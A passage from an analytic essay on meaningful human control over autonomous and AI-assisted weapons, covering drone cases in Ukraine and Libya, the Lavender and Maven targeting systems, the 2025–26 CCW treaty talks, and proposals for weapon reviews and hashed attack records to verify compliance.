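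None of the four questions has an answer here. Somebody may have sent the drone after one truck and watched it arrive, or released it over a road with instructions to attack whatever moved. People on the ground could not have told the difference, because the drone looks the same in both cases. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that even taking the weapon apart may not reveal everything it can do. The institute does not doubt that the drones breached the arms embargo on Libya, since proving that requires only showing where they came from. A rule about autonomy is harder to enforce because the evidence is in the software and the operator's instructions.

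### Ukrainian and Russian drones that lose their link

Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack on their own. The most common are lock-on drones. If the link fails, software steers them to the vehicle the pilot chose. According to Trench Art, a military news site, this guidance spread among short-range Ukrainian drones in 2025 and among longer-range ones in 2026. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, still described pilots as flying the drones by hand until the last stretch.

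The pilot has seen on video which vehicle the drone will attack, but can change nothing once the link is lost. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and a bus could pull up beside the target in that time. A shell fired from a distant gun takes longer than that to arrive, and nobody can recall it either. The pilot and the commander are the obvious people to answer for the result. The quality of their control depends mostly on how well the camera showed the target and its surroundings before the link was lost.

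Soldiers and manufacturers told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A hit presumably means that the drone reached the target the pilot chose, so the figure doesn't measure whether the pilot chose correctly. It may also be too high, since manufacturers were among those interviewed. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with moving vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris, an error that might have hit bystanders in a busy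 street.

In other drones, the software takes over earlier. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian officials said that an operator flies a long-range drone to a target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. How much the operator controls depends on what the drone is told to look for. If somebody has loaded a picture of one fuel depot, the operator knows the target in advance, and the software only has to find it. If the instruction is to attack any fuel truck in the grid, the operator knows only the area and the type of target, and the weapon selects the truck.

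The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine sends against supply lines 30 to 200 kilometres away, closely resembles the hypothetical quadcopter that hunts army trucks. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, calls its guidance semi-autonomous and cites analysts' assessment that drones of this class made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. To judge human control, an investigator would also need to know how many civilian lorries the drones hit, and whether a pilot had picked each vehicle before the software took over.

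CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems in Ukraine typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. There are signs that this is changing. *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Ukrainians examined a Russian Molniya drone that had struck a facility and found a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but it doesn't show that the drone selected its target. A camera and a computer can also guide a drone to a fixed place by comparing the ground with a map. Cruise missiles do much the same, and the signatories of the 2015 letter excluded them from the ban they proposed.

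The newest report concerns an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 by Russian drones with autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. She also relays analysts' warnings that Russia is using its recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems. The existence of such designs does not establish that any drone over Kyiv selected its own target. This distinction matters a great deal in a city, where a target profile broad enough to find something will probably match many civilian objects.

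Most of this evidence comes from soldiers, officials and companies with an interest in the war or in selling drones, and the drone usually destroys itself. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Jamming disrupts data links, which makes armies want autonomy but also removes much of the evidence of how they use it.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

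Israel's Lavender is the best-known decision-support system. It only proposes targets, and people decide whether to attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects.

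One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

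Checking the target's sex would catch an error only if the software had marked a woman. The officers' examples of errors included men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An officer who checked only the target's sex would approve all of these men as targets. The officer could refuse but had no information that gave a reason to, so in practice the software made the decision.

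The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. This denial does not fully answer the accusation, because an army can require independent verification while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend 20 seconds on it. Records of when officers opened and approved each file, and how many they rejected, would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

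The account is more credible because six officers described the same practice, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves. But they may have seen only part of the process, and outsiders cannot question them. The 20-second and 10% figures are therefore serious allegations, not findings by an inquiry. The 10% figure also covers only whether a man belonged to an armed group. Even if he was identified correctly, a bomb on his house could kill too many of his neighbours.

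### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources on one map. The system included the language model Claude, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes it.

Journalists have described Claude's role in at least three ways. Yu, relaying the Washington Post in September, wrote that the military used the chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets. According to the Post's March report, reprinted as The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the military struck that many targets with the help of AI. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Post for the claim that the system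 suggested "hundreds" of targets. The number of strikes is the best-sourced figure, because Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes it to US Central Command, but the number of targets that a language model proposed is unknown.

Claude's role in finding targets may be fairly small, since a missile launcher could have been on the list before anyone consulted it. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain that separate computer-vision models find objects in satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around them, which a person then validates. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of these detections.

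People often infer from the pace that nobody can have checked the targets properly. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer working through 1,000 targets without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers working in parallel would have 14 minutes each, and a hundred would have almost two and a half hours. The calculation says little about control until the Pentagon reveals several other things:

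- *When the review began.* The 24 hours are the time it took to strike the targets. If ten people had spent eight hours a day on the list for the previous month, they would have had about two hours and 24 minutes for each target.
- *How many people had to approve each target.* If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to review it, ten reviewers would have less than five minutes per review instead of 14.
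- *What the reviewers could see.* Fourteen minutes with the original images and other intelligence is worth more than an hour with the software's summary.
- *How many proposals they rejected,* and how many of the approved ones turned out to be wrong.
- *Whether anyone looked again just before the strike,* since a building may have changed its use after the first review.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's number, which suggests that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

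Mande and Allen believe that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Their most striking evidence is an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also quote Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, who said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If both figures are right, the old cell did as much analysis as about 60 full-time analysts, and 20 people who gathered no data could do only a third of that. The software may have done some of the analysis too, but that would mean people did less of the thinking, which is what worries critics. Cukor was probably speaking loosely, so this calculation is only a reason to ask for better figures.

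The software may also limit the information reviewers see. According to The Decoder, citing the Guardian, it ranks targets, recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. A lawyer who receives both the target and the argument for its legality from the same program is less likely to notice an error than one who starts from the evidence. Experts quoted by The Decoder fear "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from decisions a machine has prepared. Experiments on automation bias give mixed support for that fear.

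On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that an American investigation, then still under way, had found the United States responsible. That finding leaves open whether software proposed the building as a target, what the reviewer saw, and whether anyone had time to discover that it was a school. Outdated intelligence and a careless planner could have led to the same result without any AI.

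### Where a person decides but controls little

| Case | What the person knew | What the person could still change | Time | Who answered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol and no friendly reply | Hold fire | About a minute | Nobody disciplined | Official inquiries |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A false or misread missile track | Leave launchers on standby; abort | Unclear | Reprimand recommended; nobody disciplined | Official summary and an army insider, who disagree |
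| Kargu-2, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | UN panel with confidential sources; maker's claims |
| Lock-on drones in Ukraine | Which vehicle, seen on video | Nothing after the link fails | The last seconds of flight | Pilot and commander, in principle | Soldiers, officials and makers |
| Lavender, 2023–24 | Little beyond the software's rating and the person's sex | Reject the target | About 20 seconds | Army denies the account | Six anonymous officers |
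| Maven in Iran, 2026 | Unknown | Reject or replace the target | Unknown | Investigation of the Minab strike | Officials, press reports and a think tank |

If Abraham's officers are right, the system with the weakest documented control in the table is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved every name. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the 20-second check. The Ukrainian pilot whose drone flies on alone knows far more about the target, although that drone looks much more like the killer robots of the open letters.

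There is still a reason to treat the two kinds of system differently. Once the link to the drone fails, no order can restore the pilot's ability to stop it. Lavender's software did not require officers to finish reviewing a name in 20 seconds, and the army could have demanded an hour and a second source for each one. It would have had fewer targets, and commanders and governments, rather than engineers, should decide whether that is acceptable.

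## Writing human control into an international agreement

A treaty could specify what an operator must know and be able to change. Governments have been discussing this in Geneva since 2014 but have not adopted any text there that requires "meaningful human control". The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts settled on "control and human judgment", after removing several provisions explaining what this control involves. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the group two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

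### From guiding principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles. Article 36 (2019) pointed out that ten of them dated from 2018, so another year of work had added only one. The new principle is the closest of the eleven to a rule on human control. Under it, "human-machine interaction" should keep the use of weapons lawful, but can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An operator who approves every attack would satisfy it, and perhaps so would a programmer who chose the settings years earlier.

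Russia and the US objected to references to human control during a session that ran until three in the morning, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. In May 2023 the group's main conclusion was that an army must not use an autonomous weapon if no use of it could comply with international humanitarian law. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* calls this circular. The conclusion forbids only what the law already forbids, and doesn't help a commander work out which weapons those are.

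By then many governments wanted to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest, and one group of states had drafted a complete sixth protocol. The CCW's members did not agree to negotiate one, but later in 2023 they asked the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a rolling text, a draft he revised as the talks went on. According to the United Nations transcript of his final presentation, the group spent 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years, and many more days in informal ones.

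Governments could meanwhile vote in New York, where the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in each of three years. The figures are from the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on a draft before the full Assembly does.

| Year | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
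| 2024 | Set up informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Encouraged the Geneva group to finish its elements | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions are not binding, and voting to collect opinions does not commit a government to supporting a treaty. The first led to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which summarizes the views that governments submitted. At the New York consultations, In den Bosch defended the Geneva talks by arguing that the CCW, unlike some other weapons treaties, includes all major military powers (Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

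### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

The GGE on LAWS put its control provisions in the third of five boxes. Paragraph 6 of that box requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The paragraph therefore treats control as a means of obeying the law, and it does little to address the objection that a machine should never decide to kill, even lawfully.

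Paragraph 7 lists five measures that states "should" take:

- *A. Chain of command.* People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
- *B. Limits.* Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
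- *C. Parameters.* The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- *D. Deactivation.* Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- *E. Perimeter.* The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Measure B would require an army with truck-hunting quadcopters to limit their area and time of operation, but the draft contains no figures. A limit of ten kilometres and forty minutes would probably be acceptable. A limit of one province and one week might be too, if the commander could show that the effects were still foreseeable, which would be difficult. Measure C would prevent the quadcopters from learning in flight to target buses as well.

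Scholars disagree about whether meaningful control requires the ability to recall a weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control would say that the commander of the anti-radar munition, who cannot recall it, lacks meaningful control. The December draft accepts the munition's timer instead, because measure D says "and/or". That commander could satisfy all five measures, so the draft is close to the definitions of Kwik and of Horowitz and Scharre. The draft does not cover the gun used by the guard at the border post, because a gun that waits for approval is not a lethal autonomous weapons system.

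### Control and human judgment

American delegates would not accept the term "human control" at the March 2026 session. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and that many delegations thought this too weak. A commander could act in good faith and with care and still launch a weapon that nobody can restrain. Pakistan later explained that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act.

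In den Bosch circulated a draft of the final report in July. Paragraph 36 kept most of the December measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four of them: human assessment within a chain of command, operational limits, a rule that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The draft no longer included the restriction to military objects, but it added a requirement, which the ICRC considered essential, that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

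In the last week of talks, which began on 31 August, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" as a compromise. The United Nations transcript of the debate shows why delegations spent hours on the word order. Israel said that the old order "strongly invites" people to read it as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. The United Kingdom supported the change because armies control their forces in many ways, and direct human mechanisms are only one of them. For the British, the priority is that a person makes the legal judgment and measures of control then carry it out.

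Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgment, someone could argue that a machine controls itself. Norway called the change in word order a major concession but was willing to consider it if the rest of the package preserved the substance. Greece accepted it because the next sentence made clear that human beings exercise control.

The next sentence caused more trouble. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Pakistan read this as a loophole, because a determination made in good faith before launch could replace control. Norway pointed out that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require an attacker to reconsider when circumstances change. If a commander determines that the road is empty and launches the quadcopter, and a column of refugees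 turns onto the road ten minutes later, the commander has still met the condition in the chair's sentence, even if no one can stop the weapon.

Ireland therefore proposed that people must also be able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no human could usefully intervene. Norway answered that the proposal meant only that someone must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one, not that control must be constant. This seems a fair reading, but if Ireland meant that, it could have written it more plainly, and the word "throughout" made Singapore's worry reasonable.

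Israel objected to the chair's sentence for the opposite reason, saying that existing law does not require a human determination for each use. It wanted the paragraph to require only that the use be lawful. Under that wording, a weapon that reliably hit lawful targets would comply with hardly any human involvement, much as Ronald Arkin's robot would.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC argued that they were already a minimum, since the draft set no maximum area or time, and that making them optional would make them meaningless. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional, though a commander could not tell from that wording whether they were required.

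### The deletions

On Thursday 3 September In den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the former paragraph 34, on manufacturing and related matters. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland and Brazil warned that weakening the text further would endanger all of it.

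On Friday the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates returned at 7:30 p.m. and adopted the report that night. A week later, at the preparatory meeting for the November conference, several governments described what the report no longer included.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | What happened in the final week |
|---|---|---|---|
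| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Number of engagements | Included | Included | Left out of the chair's compromise; Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back |
| Human authority over changes to mission parameters | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Ban on systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not in those words | Included | Deleted |
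| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful systems | Included | Included | Deleted by the chair |

Some deletions came very late. That Friday, before the evening session, Turkey stated for the record how it interpreted a clause about changing mission parameters (United Nations). A week later, Norway listed human authorisation of such changes among the measures missing from the report.

Brazil complained that all earlier versions of the rolling text had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version does not use these words, though it requires that people can anticipate the weapon's effects. The final cuts therefore removed text from the first half of 2026 as well as older provisions.

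*The Washington Post* reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia were behind the cuts, citing three people familiar with the negotiations and documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that American and Russian representatives spent about 15 hours proposing changes in a room without cameras or campaigners. Each country brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many as other participants, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

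Public statements support much of this account. Austria told the preparatory committee for the November conference that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming them. The United States said there that the group had simply needed more time on some subjects, including how existing law applies and when to review modified systems. But the two countries were not alone, since Israel had asked in open session to rewrite the clause on mission parameters and the chair himself had removed the paragraph on manufacturing.

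IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) may give readers the wrong idea by reporting the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The closest provision in the December draft is measure A, under which a human assesses the legal obligations. The commander of the truck-hunting quadcopter could do that before launch, without seeing any truck. Most governments present were not asking for a rule that people must check each target.

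The remaining text still has some value for supporters of a treaty. The report states that control and human judgment are needed to uphold the law, and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. It also lists some basic measures for keeping control. The ICRC welcomed these statements but regretted that the group had mostly restated general rules instead of giving specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

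### What the governments want

Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and called work in other forums counterproductive.

The United States praised the adopted paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance because they explain these ideas in relation to existing law. It asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its lawyers had insisted throughout that the text distinguish what the law already requires from what might merely be sensible. That concern is legitimate, but if every sentence has to match existing law, the text cannot add new safeguards.

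Turkey went furthest in limiting how the text it was about to accept could be interpreted. Its recorded statement says that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control. Turkey reads "must" in the report as referring only to obligations that each state already has. It also holds that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

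Israel considers existing law sufficient and describes judgment and control as possible ways of complying with it, not as a separate rule. India supported further structured discussion but warned against stigmatising new technology or creating parallel rules. It also noted that states face different security situations. China said it supported continuous development of rules and wanted "consensus-based negotiations" on a mandate acceptable to everyone, which committed it to little. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that would build on the report and preserve the consensus behind it.

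By August 2026, a majority of the CCW's members were seeking a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) recorded a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text by August 2026, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. Norway said the elements had clear shortcomings, but negotiators could deal with them. Ireland and Brazil ruled out another round of discussion under the same mandate, and the ICRC's representative stressed that the old mandate was over.

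Singapore was among the states that took a middle position. It said many see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but doubted that one would be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons.

### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. They wanted it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises *The Guardian*. Løvold counts a dozen states that support that deadline and a clear majority that supports a slower plan, a protocol by 2028.

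Campaigners' figures for the size of this majority vary because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, according to Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries favour a binding instrument. The coalition's count of 98, taken halfway through the conference, covers states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would be about three-quarters of its members. The coalition counted only about a dozen opponents, but under the consensus rule one would have been enough to block agreement.

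Løvold followed the wording through the last two days:

1. By Thursday evening, the proposal to negotiate a protocol was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon a new version offered negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was.
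3. That night, treaty supporters accepted a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
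5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Delegates in the corridors suspected this was a tactic. The talks on a treaty mandate ended shortly before five on Saturday morning, and the conference adopted the weaker text.

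The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns for new law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

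The change of verb was probably a smaller loss for supporters of a treaty than the headlines made it seem. The two o'clock text also required consensus, so Russia could have negotiated for two years and then blocked the result. "Elaborate an instrument" also goes slightly further than the old task of formulating elements of one. Losing the presumption of a binding protocol and the mention of prohibitions was more serious, because supporters will have to argue for both again.

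### Routes outside the CCW

A majority that wants a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. SIPRI (2025) wrote that governments would have to choose at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. It mentions the General Assembly and military AI initiatives by smaller groups of states.

The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty, supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own, as the opponents of anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Inside the CCW, Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. That would help to start negotiations, but adopting the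 result would still be a problem because members are used to consensus.

South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states involved. The 156 states that voted in favor in New York might not all sign a treaty, since many of them buy weapons from states that oppose one or depend on those states for protection.

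A treaty without Russia and the United States would still bind its members and could give them a common standard for buying weapons and conducting joint operations. It would do less for a country facing the army of a state that had not joined. Supporters can therefore get either strong wording or the major powers' participation, but judging by the record of 2026, they are unlikely to get both soon.

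### Whether the vagueness helped

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" was partly a strength, because governments that disagree about the details can all endorse an open phrase, and its meaning can become more specific later. Crootof wanted existing humanitarian law to set the minimum for any interpretation. In the Geneva talks, a sponsor of the draft sixth protocol made a similar case for a short text with clear core rules that could be developed in more detail later (United Nations). Article 36 took a middle position at an online consultation in May 2025, treating the phrase then under discussion as a shorthand that needs specific rules (Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

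Critics reply that an open phrase hides disagreement. Everyone can sign it because nobody has to change anything, and no one can enforce it.

The drafting record supports Crootof's argument up to the summer of 2026. Russia and the United States had once objected to any reference to human control, yet both joined a consensus that it is needed. Governments also moved from a slogan to arguing about technical details. The draft of July 2026 covered area, duration and deactivation, none of which the 2019 principles mention, as well as changes to mission parameters.

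The critics' case rests on the last week. Norway, Turkey and Russia joined the same consensus, but they would apply different standards to the same attack. Suppose an army sends quadcopters to hunt trucks over a city for two days and cannot recall them. Norway would say that people must be able to act on their judgment when circumstances change. Turkey would ask only whether existing law forbids the attack, and Russia would let the army choose its method of control. Existing law may well forbid the attack, but then the new words add nothing.

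A rule can work even if it is vague. Proportionality has no formula, yet governments accept that it binds them and argue about how it applies. The vagueness of "control and human judgment" is more damaging because governments disagree about whether the phrase requires anything new. Turkey's lawyers can cite its recorded statement whenever someone claims that the phrase has acquired a stricter meaning.

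But the critics cannot conclude that clearer wording would have succeeded in Geneva. Delegations cut the parameter clause and the ban on unpredictable systems, both fairly definite, and kept the general phrase. When delegations can veto a text, an opponent can single out a specific safeguard for removal. Negotiators who can vote could keep the July list and perhaps add figures for particular weapons. The expert group could also return to that list in 2027, since Ireland and others insist that the lost provisions are still relevant, but it would need the agreement of the delegations that removed them.

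## Enforcing the requirement: weapon reviews, attack records and supply contracts

If governments put the July safeguards back into their text in 2027, somebody will still have to check whether armies obey them. An inspector can count missiles or measure the calibre of a tank gun, but would learn little from looking at the truck-hunting quadcopter, because its software determines whether it attacks on an operator's command or by itself. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann acknowledges in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that inspectors could in principle read the software. But armies would find that far too intrusive, and an army that allowed it could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

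A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and attachment points under the wings are visible from outside. But Altmann doesn't expect the roughly 40 countries that own armed drones to give them up soon. Even that check would be hard to apply to hobby quadcopters, since a soldier can tape a charge to one in minutes.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which came with no verification measures. But an army gives up little by going without those weapons, whereas keeping an operator in the loop could put it at a serious disadvantage when the enemy jams its radio links. Its rivals will therefore want evidence that it is keeping one there. That evidence could come from the army's own lawyers, from records of each attack,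 or from the company that supplies the software.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, France, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, although the American armed forces review new weapons under their own rules. Outsiders know of perhaps twenty states that conduct reviews regularly. The true number may be higher, because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews.

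Procedures differ between countries, but a review of the quadcopter might go like this:

1. The procurement office gives the reviewers, usually military lawyers, the design, the intended uses and the test results.
2. The reviewers check whether any treaty their state has joined bans this type of weapon.
3. They consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.
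4. They approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions, for example that nobody may use it in towns.

Some governments argue that these reviews make a new treaty unnecessary. Minor (2017), in *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, replies that reviewers can only apply the law as it stands. If no rule requires human control, they have no specific basis for asking about it. Minor therefore wants a treaty to require such control and to tell reviewers how to assess it. Minor would have them ask about:

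- *Technology.* Are the parts that identify, select and attack targets predictable and reliable? Can people find out how the system decides what counts as a target?
- *Target profile.* Which military objects fit it, and which other objects and people fit it too? What might make the matching less reliable in a different place?
- *Context.* Can the commander limit the area and the time enough to judge the likely strikes, and to allow for changes? Are the effects of the explosive acceptable when nobody knows where or when it will go off?
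- *Intervention.* How long can the system run, and how many times can it attack? What does it report back, and can the commander switch it off or change its settings?
- *Accountability.* Does the commander remain responsible for the attack, and does somebody answer for the technical performance?

Minor sets no pass mark for the answers, which also affect each other. A weapon with a broad target profile, for example, might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time. This flexibility is sensible, but two honest reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same quadcopter. The questions would still help reviewers catch things that a conventional review might miss. A reviewer who asked about the operator's role would discover that the owner can turn off the approval step in a menu, and could insist that the manufacturer remove the option.

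It is harder to say when the review of a software-driven weapon is finished. Minor would require a new review if an army connected a remotely controlled drone to a separate computer that gives it targets, or changed the sensors or software of a weapon it had already approved. An army that updates its drones every few weeks could hardly conduct a full review each time. It would need a rule for which updates require one, such as those that change the target profile or the operator's part in an attack.

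The reviewers also finish their work before the first attack. They can forbid use in towns, but they won't be there when a commander launches the quadcopter over a market. If they work in secret, nobody outside the army will know that the commander broke their condition.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann would check the attacks themselves. They propose a treaty under which a person must select every target and order every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. Since nobody can prove that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, the army would have to be able to prove afterwards that a person gave the order:

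1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from this record.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a use-of-force identifier.
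4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs the time of firing.
5. An international organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
6. Later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack, computes the hash again and compares the two.

Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. With a typical 256-bit hash, an altered record has about one chance in 10^77 of matching by luck. The army can therefore keep the record secret for now, but once it has handed over the hash, it cannot change the record undetected. The second glass box links the record to the weapon. If it holds the console's identifier, the console and the weapon were in contact, and if the command came before the shot, it could have caused it.

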